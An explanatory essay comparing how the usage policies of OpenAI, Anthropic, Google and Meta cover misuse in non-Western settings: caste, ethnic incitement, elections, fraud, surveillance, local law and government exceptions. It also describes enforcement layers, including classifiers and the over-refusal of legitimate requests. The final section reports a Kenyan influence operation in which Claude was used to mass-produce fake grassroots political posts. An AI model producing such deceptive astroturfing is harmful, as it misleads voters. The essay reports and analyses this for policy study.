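# Do AI Usage Policies Cover Misuse Outside the West?

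## What is a usage policy, and what counts as covering a harm?

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's published rules on what people may not use its models for. Typical entries are fraud, malware, harassment, incitement to violence and sexual material involving children. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each apply one policy to users everywhere. But some of the most damaging misuse in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East takes forms that the large developers, most of them American, seldom see at home. Examples are incitement against an ethnic group before an election, recruitment by militias, and theft from mobile-money accounts, which people hold with a phone operator and use by phone, often without a bank. Whether the policies cover such harms depends a good deal on what "cover" means.

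### Whom the rules bind

A usage policy is part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the company's *Usage Policy*, so anyone who opens the Claude app has agreed to it. The policy's definition of a user also includes companies that build products on Claude, customers who reach the model through a cloud provider, and the end users of all those products. A farmer who uses an advice service built on Claude falls under the policy even if she has never heard of Anthropic. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal.

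Developers also write rules for the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to respond, and OpenAI trains them towards it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model, the usage policies cover what people do with it, and monitoring and enforcement are further layers of the product. Anthropic uses a counterpart in training, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. This matters for unfamiliar harms, because a model with sound judgment may decline a request that nobody at the company thought to prohibit, provided it recognises what the request is for. If it doesn't recognise the purpose, it may help with something that the usage policy plainly bans.

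Usage policies are also separate from frameworks for catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A fraud that empties ten thousand phone accounts falls far below that threshold, so any prohibition on it has to come from the usage policy.

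*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's list was the longest, with 69, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates was the shortest, with six. Nineteen of the developers had their headquarters in the United States and none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In October 2025 OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all its products, and in November 2026 it clarified or added rules on training rival models, teenagers, high-stakes decisions and national security. None of the changes in its changelog concerns a particular region or language. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) describes changes to the company's rules on cybersecurity and AI agents, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates the present text to 12 November 2026.

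### From a sentence in a policy to a closed account

Suppose a landlord in an Indian city pastes a list of rental applicants into a chatbot and asks it to use their surnames to put the "suitable" families first. Many Indian surnames indicate caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asian societies. The chatbot may therefore put Dalits, whom that ranking places lowest, at the bottom of the list, even though the landlord never typed the word "caste". How could a rule against discrimination stop this?

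To cover a harm, someone must first write a rule against it, and it helps if the writer knows about the harm, such as people losing their homes because of their caste. Anthropic lists caste among eight protected attributes in its ban on discriminatory practices. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic writes such rules. The company's Safeguards team weighs possible harms along five dimensions (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy) and asks outside experts to test its policies with difficult prompts. Consulting these experts is the most obvious way to bring in local knowledge. The experts Anthropic mentions specialise by subject (terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health), and a specialist in radicalisation may know Western Europe well but know very little about the Sahel. The only worked example is from the US. Before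 the 2024 election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue helped Anthropic find out when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to a US voting site.

A reviewer can't apply a one-line ban without definitions and examples. The reviewer needs to know, for instance, whether the ban covers sorting people by surname, or asking whether a family eats meat, which in India can serve the same purpose. Companies publish little of this guidance. OpenAI says its Model Spec omits some internal policy distinctions and includes only a few examples, chosen because they are hard cases near a decision boundary. This is a sensible way to draft a policy, but it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the examples. If none of those people has rented a flat in Mumbai, they probably won't think of the surname case.

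In the training stage, Anthropic's Safeguards team discusses with the company's training teams which behaviour Claude should and should not show. When tests turn up harmful answers, the teams can adjust the reward models, the programs that score answers during training. This process works less well for rare harms. Klyman argues that developers invest less in teaching models to refuse uses that few policies prohibit, and that data for building filters against those uses is scarce. OpenAI concedes that no training process for its own models can cover every context that turns up in real use.

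Before release, developers run safety evaluations, which test how a model responds to harmful requests and to similar legitimate ones. Anthropic tests its models with clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Its own models grade the answers, with human review as a check. It reports the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Local knowledge can be missing from both the test set and the grading. The test set may include no requests involving tenants and surnames. If it does, the grading model, which lacks the same local knowledge as the model under test, may pass a bad answer because it treats the answer as just a neatly sorted list.

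Once the model is in use, classifiers do part of the enforcement. A classifier is a program that labels requests or answers as allowed or prohibited. Anthropic's are versions of Claude, each checking for a particular type of violation during the conversation. When a classifier flags something, it can trigger extra instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. But a sociologist who sorts survey respondents by surname to measure exclusion sends almost the same request as the landlord, and a classifier that treats surnames only as a warning sign will block both. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic describes limiting enforcement against benign content as one of the hard parts of building these systems.

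Anthropic also monitors for misuse beyond single conversations. It groups traffic into topics, summarises account activity to find patterns that only show in aggregate, compares accounts against typical usage, and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where abusers might gather. These methods are better at detecting harms that occur in volume or are discussed on forums investigators can find and read, so one landlord with one list would not cause a noticeable spike.

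As a last step, the company can warn the user, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. This is simple when the landlord uses Claude directly, but if he uses a property-management app built on Claude, Anthropic may see only the app. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses that build such apps to store an identifier with every request and to consider giving each user one, so that they can trace a violation to a person. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly can't take this last step because, as Klyman points out, they have few ways of seeing what people do with copies on their own machines.

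### Four levels of coverage

A company could do well at the first of these steps and badly at the rest, and the harm would still be "covered" in one sense. It is better to distinguish four senses of the word.

- A harm is *named* if the policy's text mentions it.
- It is *implied* if a general rule includes it, so that a reviewer who understood the case would have grounds to act.
- It is *tested* if someone has measured how models respond to requests of that kind.
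- It is *enforced* if someone finds violations and stops them where the harm happens.

A company can meet one level without meeting another. For example, it can enforce a general rule against a harm it never named, or name a harm and never test for it.

Anthropic's usage policy names caste, while OpenAI's covers caste discrimination in housing only by implication. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes, and forbids using its services to interfere with human rights. It also bans automating high-stakes decisions about housing without human review. A reviewer could apply any of these rules to a landlord who uses OpenAI's services to choose tenants by caste. Usually a reviewer could also rely on a ban on illegal use, since all 30 policies in Klyman's survey prohibited content that breaks the law. But such a ban adds nothing where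 no law stops a private landlord from choosing tenants by caste.

Covering a harm through a general rule is not necessarily worse than naming it. A general rule applies in every country and does not go out of date, while a long list invites the argument that anything missing from it is allowed. But a general rule works only if the people and programs applying it recognise the cases it covers. Naming caste in the policy brings it to the attention of whoever writes the test set.

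Evidence for the other two levels is thinner. Anthropic says that it checks answers on topics such as jobs and healthcare for bias linked to identity attributes "like gender, race, or religion". Its examples include neither caste nor housing, but the wording could cover both, so Anthropic's account neither establishes nor rules out such testing. Evidence that the rule is enforced could be a count of accounts sanctioned for caste discrimination, or even a single described case. Developers seldom publish anything so specific. Klyman reports that of 14 developers who contributed to transparency reports in 2024, ten disclosed some high-level details of enforcement and eight disclosed whether users could appeal.

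### What "non-Western" means, and how many people it takes in

"Non-Western" is shorthand for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The label is crude, and "Global South", though more respectable, is not much better. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners about that term for *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They found that it tends to lump together more than 70 countries with different cultures and political systems, and often suggests backwardness and technological illiteracy. A South African interviewee said of China's role in building African internet infrastructure that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same." Some interviewees prefer "Majority World", but Radiya-Dixit and Christin think any term so broad will obscure the same differences.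 They advise naming the region, country or community concerned.

The advice applies especially to usage policies. Seoul and N'Djamena are both non-Western, but that is almost no help in predicting whether a classifier will work in either city. Caste has also spread with South Asian emigrants to Britain and North America, so a rule that omits it leaves people unprotected there too.

Figures on AI use have the same problem, but they give a sense of scale. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. Microsoft estimates this share from its own usage data and corrects for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. The second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition of Microsoft's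 report.

| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

Most users of generative AI live outside the West, even though the South has a lower rate of use and the gap is growing. The world average is so close to the Southern one that about four-fifths of working-age people must live in the South. Weighted by their rate of use, they make up roughly two-thirds of all users. Not all of them come under an American company's policy, since the measure is not limited to American products and many users in China rely on Chinese ones.

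The averages hide large differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore belong to the Global South on the traditional definition given by Radiya-Dixit and Christin, yet they have the highest rates of AI use in the world, at 70.1% and 63.4% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Davison (2026) notes in *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* that South Africa's rate was 23.1%, the highest of any African country in the data. A low rate of use also does not mean a low risk of harm, because a scam written with AI can reach people who have a phone but no account with any AI company.

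Language accounts for part of the difference in AI use between countries. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where low-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled data) dominate, even after adjustment for income and internet access. Developers therefore probably see the least traffic in the languages for which they already have the least material to train and test a classifier.

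## What do the published policies prohibit?

The large American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, prohibit much the same things, including violence, terrorism, fraud and illegal activity. But they word the bans differently, and some of the differences matter a good deal outside the West. The policies differ on whether they prohibit hate speech that contains no call to violence, and on how they treat harmless requests that a national law forbids.

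OpenAI's policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's on 12 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December 2024. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who uses Llama 3, an older family of open-weight models, but not to people who use only Meta's newer Muse models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
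| Hate and incitement | "Hate-based violence"; threats and harassment. No clause on hate speech | Inciting or promoting "hateful behavior"; discrimination by race, ethnicity, religion, caste and other attributes | "Hatred or hate speech"; incitement of violence | Content meant to incite violence or abuse; harassment of groups. No clause on hate speech |
| Violence and armed groups | Terrorism and violence; weapons, including conventional ones | Any act of violence; material support for people or organisations tied to terrorism, violent extremism or hateful behaviour; weapons | Violence, violent extremism and terrorism | Violence and terrorism; military uses; illegal weapons |
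| Fraud | Deceit, fraud, scams, spam, impersonation | Scams, phishing, extortion, forged documents, pyramid schemes, predatory lending | Fraud, scams, phishing, deceptive impersonation | Fraud, spam, impersonation without consent |
| Elections | Campaign messages at scale, lobbying, election interference, discouraging people from voting | False election information, fake candidate content, automated messages that hide their origin, voter suppression | Misleading claims about democratic processes, made to deceive | No clause on elections; a general ban on disinformation |
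| Surveillance and censorship | Face databases without consent, live biometric identification in public, social scoring. No clause on censorship | Tracking people without consent, predictive policing, finding content for a government to censor | Tracking people without consent. No clause on censorship | Espionage; collecting sensitive data without legally required consent. No clause on censorship |

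Google's whole list has 20 entries, and several, such as "Hatred or hate speech", run to only three or four words.

### Hate speech and armed groups

Google's ban on hate speech and Anthropic's ban on promoting hateful behaviour both cover a leaflet that calls an ethnic group vermin but doesn't call for violence. OpenAI's usage policy is less clear because it mentions only "hate-based violence", a phrase already used in the October 2025 version. A reviewer could try to apply OpenAI's bans on harassment and defamation, but both fit attacks on individuals better than attacks on ethnic groups.

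OpenAI addresses hate speech mostly in its rules for the model. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec prohibits the model from generating hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises (OpenAI, 2025). The rule has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. Prohibited content is still prohibited in another language, so the ban as written also covers Amharic and Burmese. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes made to the Spec on 18 August 2026, none of which concern hate or local law.

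So ChatGPT should refuse to write the leaflet. But the Spec binds only the model. If the model doesn't recognize that the leaflet is hateful and writes it, the person who asked has broken no OpenAI rule on hate speech. OpenAI could still close the account, because it reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone, but that provision doesn't specify what a reviewer should look for.

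The Spec's list of protected groups is "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." It doesn't name ethnicity, tribe or caste, so "race" or "etc." has to cover them. The worked examples would be especially familiar to an American reader. They include an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that excludes white people, a pupil taunted for being gay, a request for reasons to put Christians in camps, and an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s. A model can generalise from these examples to other countries, but they give it little help with insults that only a local audience would recognise.

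OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise or classify this text even if it should not write such text itself, which content moderators need it to do. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the text and other tools can translate it. This argument is weaker for languages that other tools translate badly.

The four policies rely on the words "terrorism", "violence" and "extremism" to cover armed groups. None defines terrorism, lists organisations or mentions militias. The Spec bans content that praises, endorses or aids "extremist agendas that promote violence", and each of its examples about a named organisation concerns ISIS. One model answer includes the fact that the United States, the United Nations and the European Union have designated ISIS a terrorist organisation. A reader could infer that designation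 is decisive, although the rule doesn't require it.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned users from depicting support for organisations associated with terrorism or hateful behaviour. The current text bans *material* support, a term used in American counter-terrorism law for such things as money, training and personnel. A song praising a militia depicts support, but it is doubtful that it counts as material support. To prohibit the song, Anthropic would have to rely on its separate ban on promoting violent extremism and decide that the militia is extremist.

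### When caste entered the list

Anthropic is the only one of the four that names caste, and it added the word recently. In 2024 its list covered race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation and "any other identifying trait". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded almost the same list earlier in 2026, with "national origin" instead of nationality and no mention of caste. The current text, which ConductAtlas captured three weeks before it took effect, includes caste and disability.

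The new version of Anthropic's policy also bans users from engaging in discriminatory practices, where older versions banned only promoting them. The new wording therefore covers a landlord who sorts applicants by surname, even if he doesn't promote discrimination.

But Anthropic also removed "any other identifying trait", which may matter to groups that are still missing from the list. A Somali clan, for example, is not a race, a religion or a caste, and people can argue about whether it is an ethnicity. The old wording covered clans anyway, since a clan is obviously an identifying trait. Now a reviewer has to decide whether clan is a "protected attribute", a term Anthropic doesn't define. The reviewer can decide that it is, because the list begins with "including", but someone who had never heard of clan politics would have found the old wording easier to apply.

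### Fraud

All four bans on fraud cover any scam in any country. Anthropic goes into the most detail, and its wording has become less specific to the United States. In 2024 it banned the promotion of payday loans and title loans (loans secured on a borrower's car), both familiar products in the United States. The current text bans predatory lending and abusive debt collection, which would also cover a phone app that lends small sums in Nairobi and then threatens the borrower's relatives.

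OpenAI's usage policy bans fraud and scams, but its Model Spec does not specifically address scamming. OpenAI says such violations are hard to deal with through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people later use the text. For example, a polite message asking for payment may come from a shopkeeper or a thief. OpenAI therefore handles scams mainly at what it calls the system level, which can mean monitoring for unusual activity or acting on reports. Enforcing the ban on fraud thus depends more than usual on whether the company notices violators.

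### Campaigning and deception

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most plainly about elections. OpenAI restricts campaigning even when it is honest, while Anthropic restricts dishonesty.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as creating or distributing messages at scale that advocate, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The rule applies to every user, not just to official campaigns. For example, a woman running for a county assembly in Kenya may ask ChatGPT to draft a speech that she will give herself, suggest slogans for it, or summarise polling for her staff. She may not use it to produce text messages for different groups of voters, even if an aide reads every message before it goes out. She also may not use it to decide which voter gets which message, or to run a chatbot that answers voters' questions.

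Anthropic's 2024 policy was stricter, banning lobbying and the promotion of any candidate, party, issue or position. In August 2025 the company announced that it would prohibit only deceptive or disruptive uses and those involving voter and campaign targeting. Users had complained that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The current section on democratic processes covers deception, disruption and the suppression of turnout, but has no separate clause on targeting voters. The Kenyan candidate could therefore use Claude to write honest messages to thousands of voters, as long as she didn't hide that they were AI-generated.

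Anthropic adds a long section on deceptive campaigns. The section bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of outlets that pretend to be independent of one another. These are the usual tools of an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The section also bans planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use to answer questions.

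Both companies' rules have drawbacks outside the West. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. A reviewer can also apply a ban on scaled messages without knowing whether the messages are true. Anthropic's rule requires someone to know or find out whether a claim is false, such as a claim that a polling station in Kisumu has moved, which is hard in a country where the company has few staff. But OpenAI's rule also restricts honest candidates, and a candidate who must address voters in several languages with little money may have the most to gain from the help. Neither rule deals with incitement as such. OpenAI's definition of campaigning doesn't include an inflammatory speech that a politician delivers in person, so the bans on hate and violence have to cover it.

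The Model Spec also prohibits manipulating the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. One of OpenAI's examples of a prohibited request is a question about how to turn Indian voters against the current administration. Yet the model may write a persuasive speech for one candidate if the audience is broad or unspecified, and India's more than 900 million registered voters seem to be a broad audience. OpenAI may have had foreign interference in mind, but the same question would be ordinary coming from a volunteer for an Indian opposition party.

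Google and Meta have fewer rules on elections. Google bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes if they are intended to deceive. Meta's Llama 3 policy has no clause on elections, but its ban on disinformation would cover a false notice about voting. Neither company prohibits honest campaigning at scale, though Meta forbids users to present the model's text as human-written.

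### Surveillance and censorship

Parts of OpenAI's section on privacy closely follow the European Union's AI Act. The company bans social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or in school, and predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile, all of which resemble practices the Act prohibits. The Act has no force in Uganda, but a user there who builds such a system on OpenAI's models breaks the company's rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also forbid using its image and video features to help identify a person, which would matter to anyone photographed at a demonstration.

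Anthropic's section is broader. It bans tracking a person's location, communications or associations without consent, as well as battlefield management and predictive policing. It also forbids users to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". Anthropic's policy had that clause in 2024, and the other three policies have no equivalent. An official who asks Claude to find posts insulting the president so the government can remove them breaks the rules, even if national law requires the removal.

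The policy is harder to apply to private platforms. Anthropic permits content moderation as long as it doesn't serve one of the prohibited purposes. Suppose a Pakistani forum uses Claude to find blasphemous posts because the regulator will otherwise shut it down. Under the policy's text, this could be either the forum moderating its own site or censorship on behalf of a government. Much state censorship works through private companies like this, so the choice of reading could determine how much of it the clause prohibits.

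### Whose law counts?

All the policies discussed so far use the same wording everywhere. A company can change its contract by region and still keep the same rules. Users contract with the American company, Anthropic PBC, under one version of the consumer terms and with Anthropic Ireland under a regional version. Both versions took effect on 8 October 2025, and both incorporate the Usage Policy.

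The law does vary from country to country, and every developer bans illegal uses. Anthropic prohibits violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Google refers to "applicable law", Meta to "the law", and OpenAI to "illicit activities, goods, or services". The maker of the chatbot Grok, formerly xAI, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. It prohibits attempts to generate content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction".

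A ban on illicit activities can cover misuse that a policy doesn't name. OpenAI's usage policy, for example, has no hate-speech clause, but its ban on illicit activities can cover ethnic hate speech in Kenya, where such speech is illegal.

Clauses that prohibit illegal use also make it a violation to break a bad law. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 made "promoting" homosexuality a crime. If a health worker in Kampala asked a chatbot for a leaflet telling gay men where to get an HIV test, a prosecutor might call this promotion. Read literally, Anthropic's policy would then prohibit her request, even though the same policy forbids discrimination on the basis of sexual orientation. Under SpaceXSI's wording, just trying to generate the leaflet would be a violation.

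The word "relevant" in SpaceXSI's clause is also ambiguous. Thailand punishes insults to the king with prison. A Thai exile in Berlin who drafts an essay against the monarchy breaks no law in her own jurisdiction, so Anthropic's clause doesn't prohibit the essay. Under SpaceXSI's clause, the relevant jurisdiction could be Germany, where she writes, or Thailand, where her readers are.

The clauses protecting human rights do not solve the problem. OpenAI's ban on interfering with human rights restricts what a user may do to other people, so a policeman who used ChatGPT to draw up a list of gay Ugandans would break the rule. But the ban does not protect the health worker if OpenAI decides that her leaflet is illicit. None of the four policies in the table makes an exception for laws that themselves violate human rights.

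The clauses let a company choose whether to act. Anthropic, for instance, "may" warn a user or limit access. A developer can ignore a law it finds abhorrent, and perhaps most would, at least until a government complained. But the health worker can't know in advance whether the developer will. If she lost her account, she might not learn why. According to Klyman, only two of ten leading developers in a 2023 survey gave users any justification when they enforced their policies.

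OpenAI has set out in the most detail how its models should treat such laws. Under the Model Spec, the model should respect local law where OpenAI deploys it locally, but only in ways consistent with a set of "red-line principles". These rule out helping with persecution, mass surveillance, torture and genocide. If a local law requires the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. A Thai user would then at least learn that the law required the answer to omit something about the monarchy.

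Another principle is that people should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety, which arguably includes the location of an HIV clinic. Under the Spec, the model will still give such information where the principles require it. However, OpenAI makes this commitment only for its direct-to-consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require it. The health worker might therefore get an answer from ChatGPT but be refused by a phone company's assistant that runs on the same model.

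In a June 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its ban on illegal activity includes war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, torture and mass domestic surveillance. A government that spies on its whole population can usually pass a law allowing it, so OpenAI cannot mean that national law always decides what is illegal. The usage policy doesn't explain this, and a user who read only the policy would find the word "illicit" and probably think of the local penal code.

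A lack of local law can also cause problems. Google's policy lists using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent" as an example of a violation, and Meta forbids collecting sensitive information without the consents that applicable laws require. A country with no data-protection law may not require any consent. Google's separate ban on tracking people without their consent doesn't depend on what the law requires.

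A developer can also set its own standard and apply it everywhere. Anthropic defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", so a user in a country with a lower age of majority can't appeal to local law. Similar wording could protect health information or peaceful criticism of a government. The governments concerned are a more likely obstacle than the drafting, because they could fine the company or block its service.

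### Exceptions for governments

Governments can also obtain permission to do what other users may not. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the contract and other safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. Its policy has included this clause since at least June 2024. Google may make exceptions for anyone, on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions might permit the Ugandan leaflet, but they might also benefit a ministry that makes a plausible case about public safety.

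OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires the company's review and approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and allows case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI gives the United States a "distinctive role" and expects to prioritise key American allies and partners. An alliance alone is not enough, because the company also considers democratic governance, respect for human rights and the quality of oversight. It acknowledges that some important American partners may not fit a framework based on democracy.

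The same document prohibits mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as surveillance by a government of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. The surveillance prohibition would therefore apply if Pakistan's intelligence service monitored everyone in Karachi, but not if an American agency monitored the same people from Maryland. Other limits would still apply to the American agency, including a ban on gross violations of human rights and a requirement of human judgment in high-stakes decisions.

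OpenAI applies the principles to its existing work with the US Department of War, where the contract also prohibits using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Outsiders have few ways to check this. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the agreement in February 2026, The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had offered no proof that the contract would keep to its stated limits. A person in Karachi is in an even weaker position because she is not a party to the contract and may never learn that it affects her.

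## Do the policies cover ethnic incitement around elections?

All four developers prohibit asking a chatbot for a leaflet that urges people to attack an ethnic group. But much of the incitement that election monitors worry about contains no such call. It may be an insult that only locals understand, a rumour that the other side is about to attack, or an old video with a new caption.

### What makes speech dangerous

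In many countries parties divide along ethnic, religious or caste lines, so an insult to a candidate's voters can sound like an insult to a whole community. In Kenya, President William Ruto, a Kalenjin, won the 2022 election with Rigathi Gachagua, a running mate from the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Gachagua has since joined the opposition, and both men also want support from the Luo, another large group.

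Violence after Kenya's December 2007 election killed about 1,200 people and displaced hundreds of thousands. The death toll comes from *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, puts the toll at 1,300. The Board lists ethnic hate speech and incitement among the violence's many causes. Kenyans next elect a president in August 2027.

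Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, uses the term "dangerous speech" for speech that has a special capacity to set off violence against a group. In her framework, the danger depends on the message, speaker, audience, context and medium. Suppose a text message warns that young men from a neighbouring community will attack tonight. Office workers in Oslo who get it from a stranger will be puzzled, but if a respected elder sends the same text on the night of a disputed count to farmers who lost relatives after the last election, some of them may reach for weapons.

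The project's practical guide, *Dangerous Speech*, lists hallmarks of dangerous messages, such as dehumanising the other group, claiming that it attacks women and girls, and questioning the loyalty of people on one's own side. Another is "accusation in a mirror", in which the speaker accuses the other group of planning the violence that he wants his own side to commit. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) explains that this works because a false rumour of an attack can make violence look like justified self-defence. Such a rumour is just as dangerous when the person who passes it on sincerely believes it.

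Benesch's framework is most useful to people who know the place. In the Umati project, which the University of Oxford describes in a seminar notice, Kenyan monitors spent a year searching their country's online spaces with an adapted version of the framework. A chatbot usually has much less information. It has the message, but may lack information about whether the user is an elder or a student, who will receive the text, or whether someone died in the next valley yesterday. Even if a developer copied Benesch's definition into its usage policy, its reviewers could still have information on little more than one of the five factors.

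### Coded words, rumours and old videos

Coded speech sounds harmless to outsiders, but a local audience understands it as an attack on a group. The Oversight Board's ruling on the word "tugeges" shows how hard such speech is to police. The word comes from a Kikuyu verb for staring in puzzlement. During the 2022 campaign, many Kenyans used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to its list of slurs for Swahili markets in January 2024, after concluding that people used it to attack Kikuyus for their ethnicity.

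In February 2025 a Facebook user joked that a statement by Gachagua was only for "tugeges", meaning his supporters. Meta's automated system deleted the comment and recorded a strike against the user, and a moderator rejected the appeal. The Oversight Board overturned the decision because it found that Kenyans by then also used the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. Meta had already dropped the word from its list in July 2025, after the Board began asking questions, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it.

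Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state agency that deals with ethnic hatred, said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban the word. In June 2024 it warned that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", but did not add it to its lexicon of hate speech. The word is hard to classify partly because its ethnic and political meanings overlap. Many of Gachagua's supporters are Kikuyu, so an insult to them may be partisan, ethnic or both. If a rule protects ethnicity but not political allegiance, a reviewer has to decide which meaning applies.

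Rumours often work without coded words. In October 2026 a graphic on Kenyan social media quoted President Ruto as saying that he would never trust the Luo. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, found no evidence that he had said it, according to allAfrica's *No Evidence Kenyan President Said He'll Never Trust Luo Community* (2026). The quote insults the Luo, but Ruto was courting Luo voters at the time, so whoever made the graphic may have wanted to turn them against him rather than stir up hostility towards the Luo.

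Old or foreign footage serves the same purpose. On 2 September 2026 Ruto ordered the authorities to act against foreign-born small traders. Six days later a clip of burning vehicles began to circulate with the claim that Kenyans were driving foreigners out. Sylvia (2026) reported in *No, Viral Video Doesn't Show Arson Attack On Migrants' Property in Kenya* that the clip came from Uganda. People also use such footage for gentler causes. In *No, This Viral Video Does Not Show Kenyans Protesting Against Xenophobia*, Kamau (2026) traced a video of a supposed march against xenophobia to the tax protests of 2024.

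*How social media is fuelling Kenya's tribal fault lines* (Kipruto, 2026) summarises research by the civic-technology group Code for Africa on online ethnic hostility in Kenya. One fabricated graphic falsely quoted a leading senator as telling certain ethnic groups that some regions were not for them. It drew more than 204,000 views on X before users challenged it. Under posts about selected local disputes, 85% of the comments examined attacked ethnic communities, while 5% questioned sensational claims or asked for verification. Because the disputes were selected, these percentages don't describe Kenyan social media as a whole. Kipruto doesn't mention any use of AI, and a graphic with a false quote can be made in a few minutes with ordinary image software.

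Private messaging makes all of this harder to trace. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research on parties that campaign through WhatsApp in Ghana and Nigeria. Outsiders can't read messages in private groups, so a fact-checker may not see a rumour until someone posts it publicly days later. Many people never see the original. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. A rumour can spread from a phone to a talk show and then to a market, and a correction posted online may not reach the people who heard it.

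### The Kenyan operation

The best-documented use of generative AI in the Kenyan campaign had little to do with ethnic incitement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operation that the company labels GTG-54004. A single operator used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50, and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary Kenyans. The operator provided the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often supplied finished drafts too. Claude increased the number of posts and made them sound more natural.

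Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart, and singled out Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The same operator used the same template to advertise Kenyan shops, with a link in every fifth post. According to Anthropic, agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a story. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also describes a professional "disinformation industry" in earlier Kenyan elections, and believes this industry deepened ethnic and class divisions.

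Anthropic investigated the operation after OpenAI told it about repeat offending on OpenAI's own platform. It then removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built detectors for similar behaviour. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though the tone and hashtags suggested sympathy with the ruling coalition. It placed the operation in Category One, the lowest on a scale that ranks influence operations by how far they spread. The posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Anthropic concludes that they reached no real people. That is difficult to prove about public posts, but Anthropic found no sign that anyone outside the network had taken them up.

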